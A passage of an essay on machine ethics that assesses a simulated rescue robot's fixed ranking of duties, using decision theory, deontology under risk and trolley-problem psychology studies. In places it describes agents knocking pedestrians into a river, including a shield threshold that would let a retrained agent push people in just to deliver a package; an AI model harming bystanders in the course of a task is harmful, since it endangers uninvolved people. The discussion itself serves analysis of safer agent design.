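Dargasz's defence of the ranking doesn't depend on such figures, because she assumes the moral judge knows neither the drowning time nor the chance of a fall. She concludes that the ranking remains sound when the probabilities change. She doesn't think the drop to 413 rescues shows that the agent behaved less ethically, although she admits the drop might make people resent the ranking.

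The defence concerns what the judge's evidence justifies, so the actual probabilities can't refute it directly. But the same lack of evidence supports ranking not pushing first just as well. For all we know, the swimmer has only seconds left, which is a reason to hurry, but a fall may also be certain, which is a reason to hold back.

Treating every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely doesn't do much to justify the rescue either. The average is then 0.5, and we have seen that rushing can't beat a one-step wait at that value. But rushing may be better than a longer wait. Not knowing the two probabilities therefore doesn't by itself favour either side, and the answer depends largely on how long the bridge is likely to be blocked.

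A defender of the push could reply that one person is already in the water and will die unless somebody helps, while the other is standing safely on a bridge and may never come to any harm. It seems reasonable to deal with an actual emergency before a possible one.

This reply is convincing if the bridge won't clear, because waiting then means certain death for the drowning person, while pushing only puts the other person at risk. It is much less convincing if the bridge will be clear in a moment, because the agent is then choosing between rescuing someone now and slightly later. The emergency is actual, but the harm from the delay is only possible, just like the harm from a push. Besides, the person on the bridge is safe only as long as the agent leaves them alone, so their safety is a strange reason to be less careful with them.

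Even if rushing is right more often than not, it also doesn't follow that the agent should always rush. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses an example of Frank Jackson's to show why. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, even though she can be certain that it isn't the best of the three.

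The severity of a mistake matters as well as its likelihood. Suppose rushing is slightly better in nine cases out of ten and kills someone needlessly in the tenth. A judge who knew only this would have good reason not to teach the agent to rush every time. There may also be a compromise like drug A. A robot that edged forward while sounding a horn would arrive later than one that charged, and would put the person on the bridge at more risk than one that stood still. Someone who knew all the facts might seldom choose this, but it avoids the worst mistakes of both charging and standing still.

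The judge's ignorance is partly a matter of choice, too. Someone who watched the 3,000 random episodes could estimate both probabilities quite well. Dargasz thinks showing the judge these results would arguably be a problem, because they reveal peculiarities of one simulated world. But she also says the judge arguably should take the probabilities into account if they came from real-world statistics. Real life would offer other clues as well. In her examples, frantic movements suggest a swimmer has little time left, while calm behaviour suggests they can stay afloat for longer.

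Ignorance doesn't excuse a risky act if the person could easily have found out more. A driver who reverses without looking doesn't know whether there is a child behind the car, and we blame them for not knowing. Similarly, designers have no excuse for not knowing how often their robot knocks people into rivers if they could estimate it.

The judge's evidence may also be the wrong evidence, because the agent may later see things the judge couldn't. A judge who knows they lack important information has a reason to teach the agent to look for it. The fixed ranking doesn't allow this, though Dargasz's proposed priority rules based on expected outcomes would.

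### Whether the waiting agent learned the wrong lesson

Dargasz also thinks the reward-trained agent did better in the basic version because of overfitting, which means that a learning system has picked up accidental features of its training environment that don't hold elsewhere. Nobody told the agent how long people could stay afloat. It learned through trial and error to act as if there was always time to wait, which might not be true in a real river.

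Dargasz makes the same point about the agent's habit of waiting where the person on the shore falls in. If people fell in at random places, an agent waiting at one spot would neglect its delivery without helping anybody. The moral judge has no information about the drowning time, so it can't teach the reason-based agent to rely on it. Dargasz regards this as an advantage in principle, whatever the results in a particular simulation.

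She is right that the reward-trained agent's success in one small world tells us little about how it would behave in another, and it did badly when she moved it. But the 44 pushes are still objectionable, because the agent pushed people when there was time to wait. To avoid this, it would have to respond to signs of how much time is left, as a lifeguard does when judging from experience that a swimmer can last another minute. That is different from memorising that people in one simulation drown after 15 steps, which would be overfitting.

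The reason-based agent can't draw a false lesson about drowning times, but only because its ranking can't take them into account. Machine-learning researchers call this underfitting, which means that a model is too simple to capture patterns that matter. A doctor who gave every patient the same dose would never overfit to their weights, but some patients would get the wrong dose.

Dargasz takes the random version as evidence that the reason-based agent generalises well, because it kept putting the rescue first without retraining. But this shows only that the agent kept its ranking, which its design guarantees, not that the ranking suited the new conditions. To show that, she would need to compare this agent with another trained on a range of drowning times, which she suggests as future research.

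Dargasz also worries that a reward-trained agent might suddenly change its behaviour after a morally trivial change in the probabilities. For instance, it might push when the chance of drowning is 0.1 and wait when it is 0.11. The reason-based agent never does this, a property she calls moral robustness. She defines it as a guarantee that morally significant changes in behaviour are proportional to morally significant changes in the circumstances.

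However, any agent that sometimes waits and sometimes rushes must switch somewhere, and the switch does little harm if it comes where the two options are about equally good. In the earlier example with a one-step wait, that point is where q is about 0.42, and each option adds about 0.073 expected deaths. An agent that rushed at 0.41 and waited at 0.43 would change its behaviour abruptly, but the expected number of deaths would hardly change. An agent that always rushed would do almost as well near that point but much worse far above it. If the fall were certain, rushing would add 0.173 expected deaths, compared with 0.073 for waiting.

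Under Dargasz's definition, an agent can fail to be robust by changing its behaviour too little. When she raised the chance of drowning from 0.1 to 0.3, rescues fell from 761 to 413, but the agent behaved in exactly the same way. If that change is morally significant, a proportionate agent should at least reconsider what it does.

Her better point is that a designer who chooses numerical rewards may not know where the agent will switch. As with her ethical hyperparameters, this is a good reason to make the switching point explicit, but not to remove it.

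### How much risk to impose on one person

So far the calculations have treated all deaths alike, whether the robot causes them or fails to prevent them. Some deontologists, however, hold that killing an innocent person is always wrong. The robot doesn't know whether crossing the bridge will kill anybody, so we also need to ask what a rule against killing implies about an act that only might kill.

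If the rule forbids any risk of killing, however small, it forbids driving a car, but if it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it allows a push with a 99% chance of killing someone. A natural compromise is to apply the rule once the probability of killing passes a certain threshold.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a problem for this view. In their main example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting the skier, but we don't know whether the skier is doing it on purpose. On the threshold view, whether we may shoot depends on how sure we are. Jackson and Smith argue that this leads to paradoxical dilemmas in some cases.

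The difficulty appears when there are two skiers. Suppose the rule lets us shoot someone if the chance that they are innocent is no more than 5%, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule allows us to shoot each skier considered separately. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is nearly 8%, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) that the threshold view avoids these dilemmas if the rule is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 4% chance of being shot while innocent. Neither faces the 8% chance, so nobody can object to it on their own behalf.

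In the bridge case, unlike the skier case, nobody doubts that the person is innocent, but we are unsure whether the push will harm them. The reply still suggests a useful way to look at the figures, which is to consider how rushing changes each person's chances instead of adding up the deaths.

In the example where d is 0.1, S is 0.729, q is 0.5, and the agent can pull out anyone it knocks in, rushing gives the person on the bridge a 5% chance of drowning. If the bridge would clear in one step, rushing improves the drowning person's chance of survival by only 3.6 percentage points, because half the time the agent has to stop and help the person it knocked in. Putting an innocent person at a 5% risk of death for a smaller benefit to someone else would be very hard to justify.

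If the bridge would take three steps to clear, rushing at the same 5% risk improves the drowning person's chance by 16 percentage points, which is a much better case for rushing. The robot should still rush if we count a death it causes as twice as bad as one it fails to prevent, but it should wait if we count it as four times as bad. We can't calculate which weight is correct, or whether 5% is simply too much risk to impose on someone who hasn't agreed to it.

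The threshold view would also let the agent ignore very small risks. Barrington (2022) notes that absolutist theories can give enough guidance under risk if people ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. This seems sensible for a robot passing a pedestrian on a wide bridge, since there is always a tiny chance that the pedestrian will stumble.

Dargasz's agent already has a threshold, but it is far too high for this purpose. A neural network estimates the risk that a move will push someone into the water, and the shield blocks the move if the estimate is above 0.8. This caused no trouble in the basic version, where a collision always pushes the person in, so the network's estimates for steps onto an occupied square were between about 0.81 and 1.01.

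The random version used the same network, which had learned that collisions always push people. If Dargasz retrained it in a world where collisions push people only half the time, its estimates should settle near 0.5. With the threshold still at 0.8, the shield would then classify barging across the bridge as safe. The agent would no longer detect any conflict between its duties, and it could knock people into the water just to deliver its package. A designer would need a much lower threshold, and should base it on how likely the person is both to fall and to be seriously hurt.

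Looking at each individual's risk also has a limitation. Suppose the same commuter meets a rushing robot on the bridge twenty times, with a 4% chance of dying each time. Each push is below the 5% threshold, but together they give the commuter about a 56% chance of being killed. The approach of Aboodi and colleagues seems to handle this, since one person bears the whole risk and can object to it. If the robot instead meets twenty different people, the chance that somebody dies is the same, but each person faces only a 4% risk. People deciding whether to use such robots would surely care about both cases.

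Fixed rankings can also go wrong in the other direction. Dargasz mentions the charge of fanaticism, which critics make against deontologists who refuse to break a moral rule even to prevent a catastrophe. An agent that always puts the rescue first has a similar fault, because it pushes someone off the bridge no matter how little the rescue would achieve.

Even when the figures favour rushing, the robot doesn't necessarily have to rush. Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, point out that decision theory requires us always to choose the best option, while deontology is more permissive. A deontologist could therefore say that when the benefit is large enough, the robot may either impose the risk or refuse. Designers could then choose a more cautious robot without doing wrong, at least when the advantage of rushing is modest.

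Expected deaths also leave out people who are put at risk but not harmed. In the first set of random episodes, the robot ran at 1,000 people on the bridge, and the 544 who kept their footing add nothing to the death count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the moral significance of such unrealised risks among the things that may be hard to accommodate in standard decision theory. Most of us would be angry with a driver who sped past us with inches to spare, even though the car missed.

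## What people judge about pushing

Psychologists have tested a case very similar to the bridge case, with a trolley instead of a river. The trolley is heading for five workmen. Joe, a bystander, can save them by hitting a switch that diverts it, but the switch is across a high, narrow footbridge and another man is in the way. If Joe reaches the switch in time, he will knock the man off the bridge, and the fall will kill him.

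Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, gave two versions of this story to separate groups of 70 people. In "obstacle collide", Joe runs into the man while crossing the bridge, and the man falls. In "obstacle push", Joe has to push the man out of his way. On a nine-point scale, where higher numbers meant more morally acceptable, people rated Joe's action 6.25 on average in the collision version and 4.98 in the push version.

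The same man dies in both versions, and the same five people live. Yet the push scored more than a point lower, which is a little over half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual ratings vary. The middle of the scale is 5, so on average people leaned towards accepting the collision and were about evenly balanced on the push. (An average near 5 could also mean that many people found the push fine and many others found it terrible.)

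The familiar finding that most people think it wrong to push someone off a bridge comes from the footbridge case, where the man's body stops the trolley. That push had an average rating of only 3.89, but we can infer little from this about how people would judge a rescuer who knocks someone off a bridge while trying to reach somebody else.

### Why the footbridge push scores so low

Greene and colleagues suspected that people were reacting to what they call personal force. An agent applies personal force when the force that hits the victim comes from the agent's own muscles, as in a push with the hands or a stick. Shooting someone doesn't count, because an explosion drives the bullet, and neither does dropping them through a trap door, because gravity pulls them down.

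The researchers wrote three variants of the footbridge case to separate personal force from touching the victim and from standing close by. In one, Joe pushes the man with a pole. In the other two, he opens a trap door under the man by hitting a switch, which is either next to the man or some distance away. The table shows the ratings for these cases and for the two obstacle cases, which came from a second experiment using the same scale.

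| Case | What Joe does | People asked | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard footbridge | Pushes the man with his hands, and the man's body stops the trolley | 154 | 3.89 |
| Footbridge pole | Does the same with a pole | 72 | 4.15 |
| Obstacle push | Pushes the man out of the way to reach a switch | 70 | 4.98 |
| Remote footbridge | Opens a trap door from a distance, and the man's body stops the trolley | 82 | 5.02 |
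| Footbridge switch | Does the same from beside the man | 160 | 5.14 |
| Obstacle collide | Runs into the man on the way to a switch | 70 | 6.25 |

It made no significant difference whether Joe used his hands or a pole, or whether he stood near the man or far away when he opened the trap door. But people rated pushing with the pole significantly lower, by about a point, than opening the trap door from beside the man. They seem to object to the shove itself, whether or not Joe touches the man.

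In a smaller experiment, 91 people judged a version of the problem in which a speedboat can save five drowning swimmers only if it gets rid of some weight. One passenger can't swim and will drown if he leaves the boat. People rated the act on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Pushing the passenger out by hand averaged 2.28, pushing him with an oar averaged 2.33, and accelerating so sharply that he tumbled off the back averaged 3.3.

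The passenger resembles the person on the bridge, since nobody uses his body to save the swimmers and the rescue would go better if he weren't there. The low ratings therefore count against pushing, but we can't compare them directly with the nine-point ratings. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but optional would answer 4, so even a fairly small number of people who answer "forbidden" will pull the average below 4.

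### When a shove matters and when it doesn't

In the obstacle collide case, Joe ran into the man with the force of his own body, so personal force can't be enough to make people disapprove. Greene and colleagues thought personal force mattered mainly when the agent also intended the harm as part of the plan.

They tested this by comparing the two obstacle cases with two where Joe only throws a switch. In the "loop" case, he diverts the trolley onto a side track that leads back to the five workmen. A man on the side track stops the trolley with his body and dies, so Joe is using him. In the "loop weight" case, a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley, so his death is a side effect. Both cases averaged about 5.9, so using the man made no detectable difference when Joe didn't shove anyone.

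The obstacle collide case, which has a shove but no intended harm, didn't differ significantly from the two loop cases either. The obstacle push scored lower than each of the other three. The researchers call this an interaction because personal force lowered the ratings only when the harm was also intentional.

The interaction between personal force and intention was real but small, explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left over. Greene and colleagues also found it when they reanalysed older data on 19 dilemmas. On the seven-point scale, ratings of intended harm averaged 2.92 with personal force and 3.58 without it, while ratings of side-effect harm averaged 4.53 with personal force and 4.25 without it. In these data, intention still made a difference without personal force, though a smaller one.

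In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) calls this theory only approximate, partly because it doesn't explain why the obstacle push was rated higher on average (4.98) than the footbridge push (3.89), when both involve a deliberate shove. Greene and colleagues had suggested that people object less when the agent doesn't use the victim. If so, ordinary judgements rank the two pushes in the same order as Quinn's view, which holds that exploiting someone is harder to justify than removing them. Greene doubts that muscle force matters morally, so he wouldn't take the ratings as a guide to what Joe may do.

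### Whether the robot collides or pushes

Joe doesn't need the man to fall in either obstacle case. In obstacle push, Joe needs the man out of the way, but as Greene and colleagues point out, the harm that follows isn't strictly necessary. The cases differ in whether Joe makes a separate pushing movement to clear his path.

Dargasz's simulated agent makes no pushing movement, so the bridge case is closer to "obstacle collide", the version people found more acceptable. A robot that stopped, reached out an arm and shoved the person over the railing would be closer to "obstacle push".

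However, people might not see the robot's behaviour this way. Someone who heard only that it "decides to push", in Dargasz's words, would probably imagine a deliberate shove. The robot's explicit reasoning could also make the collision sound more deliberate than one caused by a bystander running blindly across a bridge.

A robot also has no muscles, so on a strict reading it can never apply personal force. People may treat its motors as equivalent to muscles, or they may see a collision with a delivery robot as more like the speedboat's sharp acceleration. Which view they take probably matters little for a collision, because personal force made no significant difference when the harm was a side effect, but it could matter a lot for a robot that shoves people with an arm.

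### The same stories in 45 countries

Greene and colleagues recruited their main groups in public places in New York and Boston. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated the experiments in 45 countries, with at least one on every inhabited continent. They grouped the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters.

Personal force lowered people's ratings in every cluster, so the dislike of shoving doesn't seem to be peculiar to Americans. In the United States and the Western cluster, force also interacted with intention. In the Eastern and Southern clusters, the evidence for this interaction was inconclusive because the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded. People there may still distinguish a push from a collision.

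Bago and colleagues found no strong link between people's judgements and how individualist or collectivist they were. But other research suggests that culture affects how readily people accept a sacrifice at all. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to the switch, loop and footbridge versions of the trolley dilemma. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, people in every country ranked the three in the same order, but people in Eastern countries accepted the sacrifice less often than people in Western ones. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were similarly less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for the greater number.

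A survey in one country might show which kinds of push people everywhere find worse, but not how many people in other countries would accept a given push. A moral judge who trained a robot on American opinion could easily give it a ranking that most people in another country would reject.

### One life for one

In all these stories, sacrificing one person saves several others. Joe saves five people, and in the main studies of robots the number is four. In the bridge case, the push would save only one person, so the ratings probably overstate how acceptable people would find it if it were fatal.

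*Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* found that people were more willing to act, and more likely to recommend acting to others, when it would save more people. This was true in both the footbridge and switch cases. But acting saved more people than it killed in every version, so applying the trend to killing one person to save one other means extrapolating beyond the data.

People's explanations for their answers suggest that approval would fall a long way if the act saved only one life. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless somebody diverts it towards one. They used a language model to help sort the written explanations by theme. The number of lives was the main theme in 60% to 68% of them, depending on who was making the decision, and that reason doesn't apply when one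 life is weighed against one other.

Some people might still accept a push because they think an actual emergency comes first, or feel that a rescuer who has set out to save someone shouldn't give up. The stories also rule out pulling the victim to safety afterwards. People might be more willing to accept a push if that were possible.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes another set of experiments about a rescue at sea. Two drunk people have caused an accident, and a rescuer can save either them or one innocent victim. People accepted either choice from a human lifeguard, but thought it was bad for a robot to save the two who were at fault. Nobody is pushed in this story, but it shows that people don't always want a robot to save the larger number. They may care a great deal about who is innocent, and the person on the bridge has done nothing wrong. They might have especially little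 sympathy for a robot that endangered that person to save somebody who had drunkenly jumped in.

### Robots and people in the same dilemma

People may hold a robot to a different standard than a human like Joe. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) presented the mine train story in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many*. They found that people generally thought a human was permitted to sacrifice one miner but blamed the human more for doing so than for doing nothing. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, which reviews this research, reports that people blamed a robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting. People also found the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a human, and far fewer called it wrong when a robot made it.

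*Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports an even sharper contrast in three later studies. People blamed the robot more for inaction than for action, but blamed the human more for action. The pattern held for a robot that looked mechanical but not for one that looked human, which is relevant to delivery robots because most of them don't look human. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports parallel patterns of blame in the United States and Japan.

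These results suggest people will be unforgiving if a robot stands by while someone drowns, which seems to favour a robot that crosses the bridge. A difference in blame doesn't show that people think robots and humans should act differently, though, and the evidence that they think so has weakened. Chen and Xie summarise thirteen studies that Malle's group published in 2025, which found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in trolley-style dilemmas. The main difference was that people blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. Perhaps they can imagine freezing in the human's place, and find it harder to make that allowance for a machine.

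Chen and Xie's own experiment, from August 2025, is consistent with this. Each participant read one of four versions of the mine train story and judged either a repairman, a repair robot, a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, or the engineers for programming it to divert the train. Participants said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it.

| Whom people judged | Said it was permissible | Said they should do it |
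|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Equal shares of people said the repairman and the robot were permitted to make the sacrifice. The robot scored slightly higher on whether it should act, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

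People might still judge humans and robots differently on the bridge. Chen and Xie cite Kneer and Viehoff's observation that such differences are unlikely to appear in dilemmas where most people already favour saving the greater number. Here there is one life on each side, so opinion may be much more evenly divided. Kneer and Viehoff also found that when something is scarce, people more often want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the best total outcome. If this preference carried over to the bridge, people might be less willing to let a robot shift the danger from one person to another.

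Greene and colleagues' results depend on intention, so they may also apply less well to robots. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) discusses more than 80 randomised experiments, which suggest that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, people would see less difference between a collision and a push when a robot did it than when Joe did. They would judge the robot harshly if the person on the bridge drowned and leniently if everyone got out alive, even if it had taken the same risk in both cases.

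However, Chen and Xie mention research in which people paid more attention to a machine's intentions when they thought it was better able to plan and act. Dargasz's agent can state which duty it acted on and which it overrode, so people might well judge it more as they judge Joe. Their judgment would then depend a good deal on whether they saw the fall as part of its plan.

### When people think about the programmers

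The mention of engineers reduced approval by about ten percentage points, although the robot did exactly the same thing. Compared with people who read about a robot with no mention of its makers, fewer people said that the programmed robot was permitted to divert the train or that it should. Fewer also said that the engineers should program it to do so. (The share who said the engineers were permitted to do so also fell, but just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. And compared with the repairman, the only clear drop was in how many people thought the programmed robot's action permissible.)

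Chen and Xie offer two possible explanations. One is that a repairman makes a single terrible choice as an exception, while engineers who program a robot to make the same choice set a policy in advance for every similar case. The other is that people don't think anyone should hand such decisions to a machine. Among people who judged the programmed robot, 12.4% gave reasons on this theme, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot with no mention of engineers.

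Both explanations count against Dargasz's agent more than against Joe. Its ranking is a policy that applies whenever the two duties clash, and anyone can read it and ask who put it there. Chen and Xie didn't say whether their robot followed explicit instructions or had learned from data, and they suspect that people would judge a robot more strictly if it followed explicit instructions. Dargasz's agent falls in between, since it learns from a judge's criticism but stores the lesson as an explicit rule. The judge is also a human influence that people could hold responsible, at least when the judge is a person or a panel.

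Eighty-nine people, about 9%, gave seemingly contradictory answers to the experiment's two questions, saying that the agent should divert the train but that doing so was impermissible. Chen and Xie suggest that they may have felt that saving lives overrode the rule against killing without cancelling it. This is close to what Dargasz means by a pro tanto reason. Similarly, someone who tells a robot to cross may still think it wrongs the person it knocks in.

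### From certain deaths to a risky crossing

People don't entirely believe what the stories stipulate about who will live and who will die. Greene and colleagues told their participants to suspend disbelief and left out 31 people who said they couldn't or wouldn't. They asked the others how likely Joe's plan was to work in real life. Those who expected it to turn out worse than in the story gave it lower ratings. The researchers warn that some people may have made up these expectations afterwards to fit their verdicts, but the result suggests that people judge partly by the odds they find realistic.

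People judging a push on a real bridge would bring their own beliefs about the odds. Someone who thinks a delivery robot is too clumsy to pull anyone out of a river will expect two deaths from a push, while someone who has seen it rescue a person may expect none. If researchers asked only whether the robot may push, they could not separate these differences in belief from moral disagreement. They would need to specify how likely a fall was, whether the robot could rescue the person afterwards, and how long the swimmer could hold on.

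A short written story also can't convey what it is like to see a machine drive into a pedestrian. Chen and Xie point out that a robot's appearance, voice and movement affect how people judge it, and that people's stated judgements may not match how they react when technology changes their actual options. Witnesses might be angrier than people who only read the story, or they might forgive the robot at once if they saw it pull two people out of the water.

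With those reservations, the evidence tentatively suggests that most people would probably object if a robot deliberately shoved an innocent person to their death to save one other person, because this is the kind of push they like least and it produces no net gain in lives. They would probably be much more tolerant of a robot that bumped into someone while hurrying to a rescue and then got both people out. The experiments provide very little evidence about cases in between, where the person who falls has a real chance of drowning.

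Researchers could easily adapt Greene and colleagues' footbridge story to test whether people's judgments about pushing a man depend on the odds that he can be saved after he falls. They would replace the five workmen with one person in the water and give different groups different odds.

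## How far intuitions can overturn a reasoned verdict

Suppose researchers ran that survey, and most people said the robot should have waited, even in versions where pushing gave slightly better odds. The robot's derivation would still be valid, but its designers would have to either change the ranking or tell people their reaction was mistaken.

The agent's ranking came from a moral judge's remark about one case. If that remark expressed an intuition, the conflict is between the judge's intuition and everyone else's. That weakens the case for favoring the ranking on the grounds that it comes from reasoning rather than gut feeling.

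### Intuitions as evidence

The philosopher Frances Kamm, known for her work on trolley cases, treats firm judgements about particular cases as data that a moral principle has to fit. Using the method of cases, she looks for a principle that explains her judgements so far, then invents new cases to test it. If the principle gives the wrong answer in a clear case, she changes or drops it.

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker 2009) discusses one of Kamm's cases. Some people thought the footbridge push was wrong because it creates a new threat, whereas pulling the lever only redirects an existing one. Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant lazy Susan in the path of a trolley. A bystander can swing them out of the way, but the lazy Susan will then hit and kill an innocent person. This creates a new threat, yet most people accept it, so the proposed explanation fails.

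Both the turntable and the bridge cases involve a rescue that sends something crashing into an innocent person. Kamm's own principle, very roughly, distinguishes the cases by how the harm relates to the good. In the turntable case, the movement that kills the bystander is itself the rescue, because it takes the five out of danger. Crossing the bridge is only a step towards a rescue, and on Kamm's principle we may not kill a bystander by such a step, even to save more people.

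Under the method of cases, one firm intuition against the push would be enough to refute a fixed ranking that puts the rescue first. Philosophers then risk fitting principles to intuitions that were never reliable. Berker notes that someone has found a counterexample to nearly every principle proposed to explain the trolley cases, and that many philosophers have given up and moved on to other topics.

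### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

John Rawls gave intuitions a weaker role in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). On his account, we start with our considered judgements, those we make calmly and with a good grasp of the facts, and look for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we may revise either one. We go back and forth until our principles and judgements fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

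*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that systematise their own judgements, much as a grammar systematises the way someone speaks. In the wide version, they also consider rival moral views and the philosophical arguments for them.

Suppose someone believes that rescues come first but recoils when the robot pushes a person off the bridge. They could reach a narrow equilibrium by adding an exception, such as "unless the rescue endangers someone who was safe". To reach a wide equilibrium, they would have to ask why already being safe should matter and consider what a consequentialist would say. They might then keep the exception or decide that it only protected their first reaction.

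A standard worry is that two people who start from different judgements may each make their views consistent and still disagree, one approving of the push and the other condemning it. Considering a wider range of arguments makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

The training of Dargasz's agent includes only half of this process. The judge's remarks change the agent's rules, but nothing the agent does is meant to change the judge's mind. To add the other half, Dargasz suggests that if the agent's reasoning keeps leading to bad results, the judge could reexamine their own reasoning and then pass the revised view on to the agent. A judge who learned that the 44 pushes in the basic simulation were probably unnecessary might well withdraw the ranking.

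### The case for discounting reactions to pushing

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) doubts that many of our intuitions deserve any weight. Philosophers often attack a theory by showing that it conflicts with common moral intuitions. Singer argues that if those intuitions are only a residue of our evolutionary history, it isn't clear why a theory should have to fit them.

Singer's explanation of the trolley cases is that our ancestors lived in small groups, where people could only hurt each other at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. We therefore evolved a fast emotional response to that kind of violence, but not to diverting trolleys with levers. Singer thinks it can't matter morally whether someone kills by a method that was available a million years ago or by one that is two centuries old. In a short commentary, *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005),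 he concludes more broadly that we shouldn't use reflective equilibrium to test moral theories.

The psychologist Joshua Greene gives this argument an experimental basis. According to his dual-process theory, automatic emotional responses drive the typical judgement that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, while slower, more deliberate reasoning leads to the judgement that it is better to save more people. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) argues that a deeper understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism over other kinds of moral theory.

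Joshua Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well for the situations the manufacturer had in mind, but a photographer trying something new has to switch to manual. Similarly, our gut reactions should serve us well on problems that we, our culture or our ancestors have learned about through trial and error. It would be a kind of miracle if they also worked well on completely new problems.

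### Whether the science does any work

Berker thinks the brain scans add nothing to this argument. He first rejects some tempting but bad versions of it. We can't dismiss a judgement just because emotion produced it, since emotions may be a good way of noticing what matters. We can't call it an unreliable shortcut without knowing the right answers, which are in dispute. Nor can we dismiss it because it evolved, since evolution presumably also shaped our preference for saving five people over saving one.

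The better version of the argument, he says, is that our reactions to the footbridge push respond to something morally irrelevant, how "up close and personal" the harm is. But a brain scan can't show that closeness is morally irrelevant. We have to judge that ourselves, and once we have, it makes no difference which part of the brain was active. So either the inference from the neuroscience is bad, or the argument rests on a moral judgement and doesn't need the neuroscience.

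He has other doubts about the better version. Once psychologists identify exactly what people are reacting to, it may turn out to matter. Critics could also make a parallel complaint about consequentialist judgements, for example that they ignore the difference between one person's life and another's, and the argument would then repeat the old dispute.

In an unfinished reply, *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), Greene agrees that he needs a moral premise but holds that the science still plays a role. Suppose research shows that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. Concluding that some of those decisions are unfair requires the moral premise that race ought to be irrelevant. But he says it would be crazy to claim that the research contributed nothing to that conclusion.

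This seems right. Without the research, people who hate racism might sincerely believe their juries were fair. But the reply supports the use of psychology in general more than neuroscience. Greene accepts this and says his argument was never essentially about brain scans, which are one of several sources of support for the dual-process theory. Königs (2018) likewise finds it unclear whether Greene's argument for utilitarianism needs the neuroscientific findings.

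Greene uses the dual-process theory to explain why the parallel complaint against consequentialists fails. Consequentialists consciously count the lives at stake and ignore everything else, so their judgement can't shift when only the manner of killing changes. He also cites patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain, who give more consequentialist answers. Berker points out that many such patients make disastrous decisions in their own lives, which makes them questionable models of good judgement.

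Greene's defence shows that consequentialist thinking is consistent about pushes and levers, but someone can consistently ignore a thing that matters. If it is worse to endanger a person who was safe, anyone who always leaves this out of the calculation will make the same mistake every time.

### The debunking argument on the bridge

An argument of this kind is called a debunking argument because it tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. Greene's version has two premises and a conclusion:

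1. The personal force of a shove strongly influences people's judgements about trolley cases.
2. Personal force makes no moral difference to whether such acts are acceptable.
3. So people's judgements about these cases respond to something morally irrelevant, and are at least somewhat unreliable.

The evidence for the first premise is good in the footbridge case, where 31% of people approved of pushing the man by hand and 63% approved of dropping him through a trap door from a distance. Berker doesn't dispute the second premise as it stands. He says no reasonable philosopher will deny that harming someone with our bare hands and harming them from far away are morally equivalent.

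Someone defending the agent's push would have to show that personal force also explains the reaction to this case, and that nothing else counts against the push.

The first of these claims is weak when applied to the simulated agent's collision, because personal force made no significant difference to people's ratings when the harm was a side effect. People who object to the collision are probably objecting to something other than personal force. The argument is stronger against reactions to a robot that deliberately shoves someone over the railing, but even then it supports discounting only the part of the reaction due to the shove.

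Discrediting the intuition against pushing someone removes an objection to the act but doesn't supply a reason to do it. In the footbridge case, pushing one person to save five still gives a net gain of four lives. In the bridge case, pushing one person saves only one, so if the fall is certain to kill, there is no net gain.

Anyone who debunks the intuition against pushing should also examine the intuition in favor of rescue. Greene complains that people feel bound to help a drowning child in front of them but not a distant stranger whom they could save by giving to charity. He mentions a student's finding that distance alone affects how strongly people feel obliged to help. The person in the water is close by and visibly struggling, while the person on the bridge is still unharmed. If we distrust reactions to what is near and vivid, we should also distrust some of the urge to hurry.

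Greene's camera analogy also supports the push less than it first seems to. People have always shoved each other near water, and children learn early that it is dangerous, so our automatic settings should be fairly good at this sort of problem. Freiman's *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* uses Greene's own advice to argue that research of this kind helps to vindicate intuition as a guide to personal conduct, even for utilitarians. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Greene discusses in a later article, is more optimistic still. He thinks intuition can be flexible and smart because it reflects a lifetime of experience.

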